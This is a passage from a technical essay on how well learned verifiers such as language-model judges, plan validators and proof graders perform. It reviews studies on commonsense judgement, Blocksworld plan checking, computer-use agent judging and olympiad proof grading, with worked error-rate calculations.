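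The objection is more damaging for some claims than for others. Marbles float on mercury whatever the annotators think, and an experiment could correct a wrong label. For physical facts, agreement is usually good evidence of truth, and disagreement mostly means that some people are wrong. But the only way to test whether a remark was rude is to ask people, so a verifier can at best estimate accurately how many would call it rude.

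### How newer models compare

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) put Whiting and Watts's two questions to 35 language models, from small models of 2022 to GPT-5. Each model's score was the geometric mean of how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median human participant. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of participants.

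A model with good judgement can still score low on this test. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80% of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The disagreement lowered its score, but being able to tell its own opinion from the majority's arguably makes a verifier more useful. The scores had no clear relation to users' preferences between models in a public chatbot ranking. Almost all models scored higher when the statements were restricted to facts or the physical world.

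Estimating how many people would agree proved harder. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say "yes". They used this share to score how commonsensical each statement was for the model, then correlated those scores with scores from real people. The highest correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human participants. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so sampling noise must have lowered the 0.60, and the models' shortfall is probably larger than the gap between these figures.

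Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for statements that divided people. The researchers suspect this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on a single preferred answer. In OpenAI's older models, the correlation with people's scores fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. All 35 models combined predicted people's scores better than any one model did, but explained only 36% of the variation.

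Most of these models are several generations old, and the test used their probabilities for a one-word answer, with no written reasoning first. The results may therefore understate what a current generative verifier could do.

*NormGym* (2026) used a much newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an easier task. AI agents tried to work out the unwritten rules of simulated social situations, such as how a queue forms, and the judge rated the accuracy of their beliefs from 1 to 7. The judge was given the true rule, so it could compare the two descriptions without knowing the norm itself. When 31 people reviewed a sample of its judgements, they agreed in 209 of 300 ratings, were neutral in 50 and disagreed in 41.

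Even with the answer supplied, about one rating in seven was a disagreement. Some of these were probably errors by the judge, but others may have been differences over how to mark a partly correct answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out that a queue bends to the left, then invented two constraints, one about the exit route and one about areas to keep clear. How many of the seven points to deduct for that is a matter of judgement.

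## Can a learned verifier judge plans?

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, such as stacking blocks in a certain order or cooking dinner. Learned verifiers have become very good at judging short puzzle plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.59% of them. Longer, practical tasks are much harder to judge. Among judges tested in 2026 on whether an AI agent had finished a job on a computer, the strictest rejected around three in ten successful runs and still accepted some failed ones.

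### How VAL checks a plan

Researchers in automated planning describe planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A PDDL problem adds the starting facts and the goal.

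Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a hand moves blocks around on a table. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes its definition. In PDDL, the preconditions for picking a block up from the table are `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The action makes all three preconditions false and adds the fact that the hand is holding the block. The other three actions put a held block down on the table, stack it on a clear block, or unstack a clear block from the one below.

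Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A tempting plan is to move C off A, put A on B, and then move B onto C. The standard plan validator, VAL, starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. It checks each action's preconditions and, if they are all true, applies the action's effects to get the next state.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
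|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty: all true | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2. Put down C | The hand holds C: true | C is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty: all true | The hand holds A |
| 4. Stack A on B | B is clear, the hand holds A: both true | A is on B, B is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |
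| 5. Pick up B | B is on the table, the hand is empty: both true. B is clear: **false** | VAL rejects the plan |
| 6. Stack B on C | | |

If the plan moves B onto C and then A onto B, each action's preconditions are true when VAL reaches that action. VAL then finds both goal facts in the final state and accepts the plan.

### A valid plan that nobody would follow

VAL certifies that a plan works in the formal model, and the model may leave out something important. Imagine a kitchen model with facts about where the food is, whether it is cooked, and whether the cook is at home. The goal is to serve cooked fish to some guests. Here is a plan:

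1. Take the fish out of the freezer and put it on the counter.
2. Go away for the weekend.
3. Come home.
4. Fry the fish.
5. Serve it to the guests.

Frying requires the fish to be out of the freezer and the cook to be at home. Both are true, so VAL accepts the plan. A person would reject it because the fish has spent two days in a warm kitchen, but the planning model doesn't include time or temperature.

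Somebody could add them, since newer versions of PDDL can represent time. But the next plan might contain a different danger that nobody listed, such as leaving the fish within reach of the cat. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives similar examples from robotics, such as pouring water into an upside-down glass or leaving the fridge open. The main argument for a learned verifier is that it reads the plan in ordinary language and can flag a danger that nobody listed. It may still miss the danger, and the first experiments on much simpler plans were discouraging.

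### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write a Blocksworld plan and then asked GPT-4 to check it. If GPT-4 found a fault, it wrote a new plan with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, an automated plan validator, then checked the 100 final plans. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 plans that VAL found invalid.

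The set-up inflates the apparent false acceptance rate of 84%. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the final plans included nearly all of its false acceptances but few of the bad plans it had rejected earlier.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 100 problems in each of four domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading names for the actions and facts. For comparison, they also used a sound verifier in each domain, such as VAL for the block problems.

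| Correct answers | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier explains the first error | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld and hurt everywhere else. Performance fell in graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and usually replaced them with worse ones. In a separate count of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, a false rejection rate of 95.8%. At that rate, it would discard about 15 of its 16 correct first attempts. A program can easily check a colouring by comparing the two colours at each connection, but GPT-4's critiques often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

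Misleading names had a similar effect. GPT-4 rejected 24 of 155 correct plans in ordinary Blocksworld but 100 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure and which VAL checks in the same way. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 calculated that 81.6% of a set of correct expressions equalled 24 but accepted only 79.1% of the set, so it must have rejected some expressions that it had just calculated to equal 24.

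The error counts for ordinary Blocksworld may be unreliable because they don't match the paper's stated accuracy. The paper reports 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections in 500 verdicts, which implies an accuracy of 82.4%, but it gives 71.8%. The counts for the other domains match their stated accuracies.

In the last two columns of the table, GPT-4 got no criticism, and the researchers repeated the same question until the sound verifier accepted an answer. With 25 attempts, this did better than explaining GPT-4's errors to it in three domains, and it kept about two-thirds of the gain in Blocksworld (32 of 47 percentage points). Resampling relies on a sound verifier, since extra attempts also give a fallible one more chances to accept a wrong answer. Even with a sound verifier, resampling has limits. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance on every attempt at every Blocksworld problem,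 15 attempts would solve almost all of the problems. Those attempts solved 68%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on some problems.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, and that language models are best used to generate ideas for a sound verifier to check. I think the first conclusion is too strong for Blocksworld, where GPT-4's accuracy was 60% when the verifier only marked its plan wrong and 87% when the verifier's feedback explained the first error.

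They also give a general reason for scepticism. Checking a solution usually takes less computation than finding one, but this should make a model better at checking only if it carries out the check instead of retrieving something similar from its training data. Their experiments fit the retrieval explanation but don't establish it, because they tested only one model with one style of prompt. A natural next experiment is to tell a model exactly how to check a solution.

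### Asking the model to check as VAL does

In work published in December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models from October 2024 check their own plans. The prompt included the PDDL domain and three instructions for each action in the plan: look up the preconditions, check whether they are true, and apply the action and write out the resulting state. VAL uses the same procedure, but here the model carried it out in text. If the model found a fault, the plan and the critique went back into the prompt and the model tried again, up to ten times. In the version that used the most compute, the model wrote five critiques of each plan and took the majority verdict.

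On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Bohnet and colleagues raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 85.5% with single critiques and to 89.3% with voting. Feedback from VAL itself raised it to 91.5%, so little was left to gain from a better verifier. They then removed parts of the critique prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks:

| Critique prompt | First plan correct | Final plan correct |
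|---|---|---|
| Everything, with five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| No voting | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Also no worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Also no domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also no three-step instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also no request to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last prompt still required the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but that gained only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from making the model write down the state at every action. Without this, it has to keep track of every block over eight or ten moves and easily misses that block B has something on top of it.

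The difference between the two studies could also come from the models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is newer than GPT-4. Bohnet and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini the earlier study's critique prompts. With problems in English, self-critique raised its accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%. When the problems were in PDDL and the prompt asked it to reason first, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The newer model therefore needed a better prompt to benefit from self-critique. The better prompt also helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than 20 points each on Blocksworld, but it didn't help the smaller Gemma 2.

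The written checks still contained errors, most of which led to false acceptances. In one critique printed in full in the paper, the model lists block b3 as both clear and not clear after the sixth action. The eight actions do reach the goal, so the verdict was right. But VAL's state could never contain both facts at once, and with a different next action the contradiction could have led the model to accept an invalid plan.

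I think the two studies are compatible. The first showed that GPT-4 was a poor judge when asked for a verdict in ordinary language, and the second showed that later models could follow a checking procedure quite well. Neither tested the kind of plan that needs a learned verifier. Every problem had a PDDL definition, so VAL could have checked the plans perfectly with almost no computation.

The most relevant result for informal plans is Gemini's 74.4% on Blocksworld without the domain definition, so it had to supply the rules itself. This is encouraging, but Blocksworld has only four actions and appears throughout the planning literature. Plans for working in a kitchen involve far more rules, few of which are written down.

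### Training a planner with VAL

Where a PDDL definition exists, VAL can also provide rewards for training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used it to train a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters to write plans in ten domains. The model first learned to imitate plans from a conventional planning program. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for each plan based on VAL's verdict:

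- 1 for a valid plan that reached the goal
- 0.1 for a plan that could be carried out but missed the goal
- −0.1 for a plan with a false precondition
- 0 for a plan with a syntax error or another failure

Oddly, unreadable text received a higher reward than a readable plan with one false precondition. This may have done little harm because the model had already learned to write well-formed plans.

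After this training, 78.1% of the model's plans for new problems in the ten domains were valid. A version trained longer by imitation alone reached 82.9%. Both versions attempted 500 problems from two new domains, and neither solved any. Their plans had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

VAL works in any domain that someone defines for it. The model trained on its verdicts didn't generalize in the same way, even though every verdict was correct. The imitation-trained version also failed to generalize, so VAL's rewards probably weren't the cause. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or had too few training domains. They also trained a planner, not a verifier, so a model trained to predict VAL's verdicts might transfer better.

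### Translating plans for a model checker

If a plan has no formal version, a language model can write one and a program can check it. Ramani and colleagues tried this with NuSMV, a model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviour for violations of a stated property. For each plan, GPT-5 turned every fact into a true-or-false variable and every action into a rule that changes the variables if its preconditions hold. A counter kept the actions in order. GPT-5 also wrote the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time, in which F(goal) means that the goal is true at some point.

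They compared this with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid:

| | Accuracy when judging directly | Accuracy through NuSMV | No verdict from NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.59% | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-4o | 80.37% | 52.06% | 34.61% |

The NuSMV accuracies leave out plans that got no verdict, usually because the translation had a syntax error. If those plans count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89% and GPT-4o's to about 34%. The formal method also took GPT-5 three times as long.

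The three-block example shows how a translation error can let an invalid plan pass even when the model checker works correctly. Suppose the translator leaves out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up. Action 5 then lifts B with A still on top, and action 6 puts B on C. The variables now place A on B and B on C, so NuSMV correctly reports that the model reaches the goal. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

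A person can read a translation and notice a missing rule, which a bare verdict doesn't allow. That might be worth losing a few points of accuracy when a mistake would have serious consequences. It helps much less with the plan that leaves fish on the counter, because the translator may not include a variable for temperature.

### Robot plans and chains of tools

*VerifyLLM* checks plans for household robots. A language model first translates the instruction into temporal logic. It then looks at each action in the plan, along with a few actions on either side, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action or to add something before it. In one example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice and never puts any tea in the cup. The system removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag.

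Grigorev and colleagues tested this on plans for everyday tasks written by a very small language model, comparing the results with reference plans. With Claude as the verifier, the average number of ordering errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47, but the number of missing actions hardly changed, going from 10.28 to 10.17. The second result is disappointing because a verifier with common sense should be able to detect a missing precaution.

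Leaving out the temporal logic made little difference, and ordering errors rose only to 9.80. The formula for the tea example suggests a reason:

$$F(\text{heat water}) \land F(\text{add tea}) \land F(\text{serve})$$

It requires the three things to happen, but in any order. A robot that served an empty cup, then boiled the kettle and added the tea, would satisfy it.

The error count is also harsh because it compares a plan with the reference position by position. One harmless extra step at the start can make every later action count as an ordering error, and a sensible plan that differs from the reference would score badly. No person judged whether the corrected plans would work.

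Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, judge a different kind of plan, in which an AI system passes data through a chain of software tools. They argue that fluent descriptions of the individual steps can mislead a language model. In their example, every step sounds reasonable on its own, but the plan creates a poster and a chart and then sends each file to the tool meant for the other.

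The verifier is a graph neural network, which represents the plan as a network of steps and passes information along the links between them. It outputs a score for the whole plan and a risk for each step and link. If the score is too low, a language model may edit the risky parts, but the edit is kept only if it raises the score.

Training required examples of bad plans with known faults, so the researchers damaged good ones. They replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted steps from the middle, or merged several steps into one. They gave more heavily damaged plans lower target scores.

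With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of plans that exactly matched the reference on one set of 500 requests rose from 34.2% to 43.8%. Asking GPT-4o to revise its own plan without a diagnosis lowered the share to 31.2%. The share was 33.0% when the researchers replaced the graph network with one that ignored the links, so using the links did matter.

These gains may depend on the kinds of damage used in training. A verifier trained only on plans with wrong tools or missing steps may not detect that a plan emails a private file to the wrong person. Exact matching also marks a plan as wrong if it does the job in another way. To check verifiers against people's views of what counts as success, researchers have had to collect human judgements, mostly of plans that an agent has already carried out.

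### Did the agent finish the task?

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. After the run, a judge reviews the instruction, the screenshots and the record of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judge doesn't have to predict what each action will do, but a run can contain hundreds of screenshots, and any of them could be the decisive one.

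Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge of this kind called the Universal Verifier. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the instruction alone, before it sees the run.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
3. It marks the criteria, and believes the screenshots over the agent's own account if the two conflict.
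4. It looks separately for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Writing the rubric is a separate first step because a model that wrote and applied the rubric in one go tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. Early rubrics also contained requirements that weren't in the instruction. The researchers informally estimated that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement during development.

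The researchers tested the verifier on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. It accepted 1% of failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second. The 8% is the better guide to future performance, because the researchers used the first set while developing the verifier. Judging by the reported rates, the first set also contained only about 60 failed runs, so 1% means at most one mistake.

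*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces examples in which the person competently did the wrong task. In one example, the user wants a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. When one model judged the runs without seeing the instructions, it called 98.9% of them successful, so catching these failures requires comparing the details of each run with the request.

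The table below gives results on the outside annotators' set and the harder part of *AgentHorizon*. WebVoyager and WebJudge are older judging methods, here using the same language model as the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Runs | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 106, outside annotators | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 106, outside annotators | 26% | 29% |
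| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 106, outside annotators | 8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, using tools to search the run | 528, *AgentHorizon* | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, using tools | 528, *AgentHorizon* | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole run at once | 528, *AgentHorizon* | 38.5% | 6.2% |

The Universal Verifier and GPT-5.5 are both cautious judges, and they make similar numbers of mistakes on very different tasks. But an acceptance from the Universal Verifier is weaker evidence of success than its 8% false positive rate suggests. The agent in that test succeeded in only about one run in six, so more than a third of the runs the verifier accepted had failed.

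Letting the judge search the run with a coding agent's tools raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy on successful and failed runs from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. The *AgentHorizon* figures in the table are low by design, because Lù and colleagues put an item in the harder part only if three other models often misjudged it. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%.

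Human labels are an imperfect standard here. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier's agreement with the outside annotators was 0.58, and the annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of the disagreement is about what the user would want, such as whether the task is done when the user asks for a table through one booking website and the agent books the same table through another.

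After giving their own verdicts, the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of those verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to the verifier finding failures that people had missed, which is plausible with so many screenshots to read. But a confident written argument can also persuade people when it's wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

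The *AgentHorizon* labels hide a similar difficulty. Lù and colleagues began with 850 recordings that people had made specifically to satisfy an instruction, then dropped 327 (38%) because reviewers raised concerns that nobody could resolve. The remaining recordings are the clearer cases, and real runs would presumably include more doubtful ones.

The judges identified side effects less often than any other type of failure. In one run, the requested project update was complete, but a message also went to a company-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge that looks for evidence of each requested item will find all of it, and so can miss the extra message.

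Screenshots may also fail to show what happened. A language model can instead write a program that inspects the machine's final state, for example by opening the saved file and reading a value. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 runs that such programs had judged and agreed with 82.5% of the verdicts. The programs apply fixed rules, as VAL does, but a language model chose those rules, so a program can run without error and still check the wrong thing.

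*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the machine after the run. In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other judges accepted the run, but the verifier found the extra clips in the recordings folder. In another case, the agent queued some media in the right order, but both other judges rejected the run because only the app's database could confirm the order. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often inspecting the machine changes the verdict.

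## How much less reliable is a learned verifier than a proof checker?

Prose proofs allow the clearest comparison because a learned verifier's verdicts can be checked against those of experts or Lean. On olympiad proofs that experts had marked, four leading commercial models from 2026 averaged between 80.7% and 85.4% accuracy across valid and invalid proofs. No comparable accuracy figure exists for Lean's kernel, whose known errors come from a handful of bugs rather than from ordinary proofs.

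### What the benchmarks measure

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a verifier can name the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error, if any, in each solution, working from reference solutions because they hesitated too much without them. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% in the arithmetic set and 51.8% in the hardest olympiad set contained an error.

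Most of those solutions are short. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 answers, and mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake, or uses a result without enough support. A process verifier with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 for finding first errors on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

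Weak verifiers fail this test by accepting nearly every step. In one answer, Gemini made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only a single input. The human annotator noticed, but an open model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs of 30 olympiad problems, each marked from 0 to 7 by an expert. The verifier is given neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. Researchers who want a right-or-wrong verdict usually count only a 7 as correct. A proof that scores 6 because of a small slip then counts as wrong, so some false acceptances on this benchmark reflect only lenient grading.

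LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs, half of them correct, written by models that gave each step in both prose and Lean. Lean checked the formal steps, and its results became the labels for the prose steps, with no human labelling. A verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly.

*LeanPRM* reports these scores for commercial models, averaged over three runs:

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench: every step right | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy | Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole answers | ProcessBench: F1 |
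|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 79.8 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs that a verifier accepts and the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. A verifier that accepted everything would score 50%. Fable's 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench means that its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 29.2%. About 30% of the proofs in the benchmark are correct, so if the two error rates were equal, at 14.6% each, about 71% of the proofs Fable accepted would be correct. If only one proof in 100 were correct, as with attempts at a very hard problem, 6% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

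A learned verifier's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six slightly older models on three sets of expert-marked proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step marking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model began rejecting valid proofs. Verdicts also changed between runs with the same prompt. On one set, Qwen gave the same verdict three times in a row for only 76.8% of the proofs.

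### Good averages, unreliable single marks

Some published figures look much better than these. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs by 14 models, using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average mark for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. When models had to sort individual proofs into four grades without the reference solution or guidelines, the most accurate, o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

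Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the missing reference material and partly to averaging. If a single mark is typically off by 2 points out of 7, and the errors are independent, the average over 30 problems is typically off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Correlation also ignores constant bias. A grader that gave every proof two points too many, with no upper limit on marks, would still correlate perfectly with the experts. A learned verifier can therefore be good enough to rank models but a poor guide to whether a particular proof is right.

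### Twenty-six proofs that four models misjudged

All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If their errors were independent, the chance that all four would mislabel a given proof would be 0.3% (the product of their error rates), or fewer than one proof in 200. Some overlap is natural because some proofs are harder than others, but 26 is a lot. The models may share blind spots, or some of the labels may be wrong.

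One of the 26 supports the first explanation. The proof has to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. It sets up an inequality, names the sum of some coefficients at step 19, and stops. All four models accepted every step. Naming a sum is harmless, so calling the last step "incorrect" is a convention, but a verifier that accepts an unfinished proof has missed an important flaw.

A second case suggests that the error is in the labels. The theorem is that any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 23 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns, determined by which of the nine primes up to 23 appear an odd number of times in its factorization. Step 5 is the argument that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so you can set that pair aside and repeat. A set of *n* numbers therefore yields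 at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs. Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and *LeanPRM* classes the prose version as an unjustified assumption.

The prose looks sound, however. Each pair uses up two numbers, and the process can't stop until at most 512 are left. The problem is in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can have the same product, as 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 do, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked step 6 as the first error, which is wrong according to the benchmark but arguably better than its label.

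An audit suggests that this isn't rare. Opus 5, without seeing the labels, reviewed 30 steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error in the unfiltered data, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. The paper acknowledges that these are mostly correct steps whose Lean versions failed for formal reasons. If the same share held for the benchmark's 100 proofs labeled wrong, about 43 labels would be mistaken, and a perfect verifier would score about 78%. Since Opus 5 scored 80.3%, the true share is probably lower. Opus 5 was also one of the four models tested, so the audit would count a bad step as sound if its error was one that these models all tend to miss.

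Claude Sonnet 5's scores are weak evidence of real blind spots. Sonnet wrote most of the proofs in the wider collection and has the lowest score of the four on this benchmark, though it has the highest on ProcessBench. A model may be especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Mathematicians could settle most of the question by reading the 26 proofs. Until they do, IMO-GradingBench is the better measure of accuracy, because experts graded it.

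### Marking proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into proofs themselves so that they would know exactly what was wrong with each one. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and matched each part to the points it earned in the marking scheme. Then they picked a target mark at random and damaged the corresponding parts, for example by applying a lemma without justification. Damaging a fundamental step lost more points, because later points depended on it. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions.

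The researchers tested 20 models in all, and measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O* is how often one grader gives mark *i* and the other gives mark *j*, and *E* is how often that would happen by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but squaring the difference makes a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

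Agreement between the two experts' marks was 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and the highest was 0.53 without them. The second setting is closer to checking a proof of a new theorem, which has no marking scheme.

Three of the four models the researchers studied most closely graded too generously. Depending on the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's scores averaged about 1.3 to 1.8 points too high out of 7, and Kimi K2.5's averaged at least 2.1 points too high.

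To improve on this, Ospanov and colleagues built a system called MABGrader. For each possible mark from 0 to 7, a model writes a case for awarding it. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair the case is. The system tries every mark once, then keeps returning to the mark *g* with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where μ̂ is the average fairness rating so far, *N* is the number of times the system has tried that mark, *t* is the current round and *c* is a constant. The second term favours marks that the system has rarely tried, so one unlucky rating doesn't eliminate a good candidate.

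| Model | Best earlier prompt, majority of 16 attempts | MABGrader, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 26.4% over ProofGrader, an earlier grading prompt, and 14% less error in the marks. The gain came entirely from the weaker graders, and none of the four reached the experts' 0.76. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with theorems nobody has proved before. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

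### One percent over a hundred steps

A verifier that judges each step separately can have a low error rate per step and still reject most long valid proofs. If it wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, independently, and accepts a proof only when it accepts every step, it will accept a fraction 0.99ⁿ of valid *n*-step proofs. That is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. To accept 95% of valid 100-step proofs, it could reject only about one valid step in 2,000.

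Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps and misses 10% of wrong ones, and a flawed 100-step proof contains one wrong step. The verifier accepts that proof if it misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other 99 steps, which happens 3.7% of the time. It accepts 37% of valid proofs of that length, so an acceptance multiplies the odds of validity by 9.9. For a ten-step proof, it accepts 90% of valid proofs and 9.1% of flawed ones, and the ratio is again 9.9. The verifier therefore rejects more valid proofs as length increases, but its acceptances are no weaker as evidence. However, a longer proof is more likely to contain an error before it is checked.

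Lean's kernel doesn't have a small random chance of error at each step that accumulates over a long proof. If a verifier had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting each valid line, it would have about a 1 in 440,000 chance of accepting Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Real verifiers make correlated errors, which changes the calculation. A model that misreads a definition in step 3 may reject every later step that uses it, and one that penalizes terse writing may do so throughout a proof. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of valid steps in a tenth of proofs and none in the rest. Its average error rate on valid steps is still 1%, but about 90% of valid 100-step proofs now pass. Predicting how a verifier will perform on whole proofs therefore requires testing it on long ones, because the average error rate on steps isn't enough.

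### Why a second opinion often repeats the first

Correlation helped in that example, but it hurts when people run one verifier several times, or several verifiers, hoping that one will catch what another missed.

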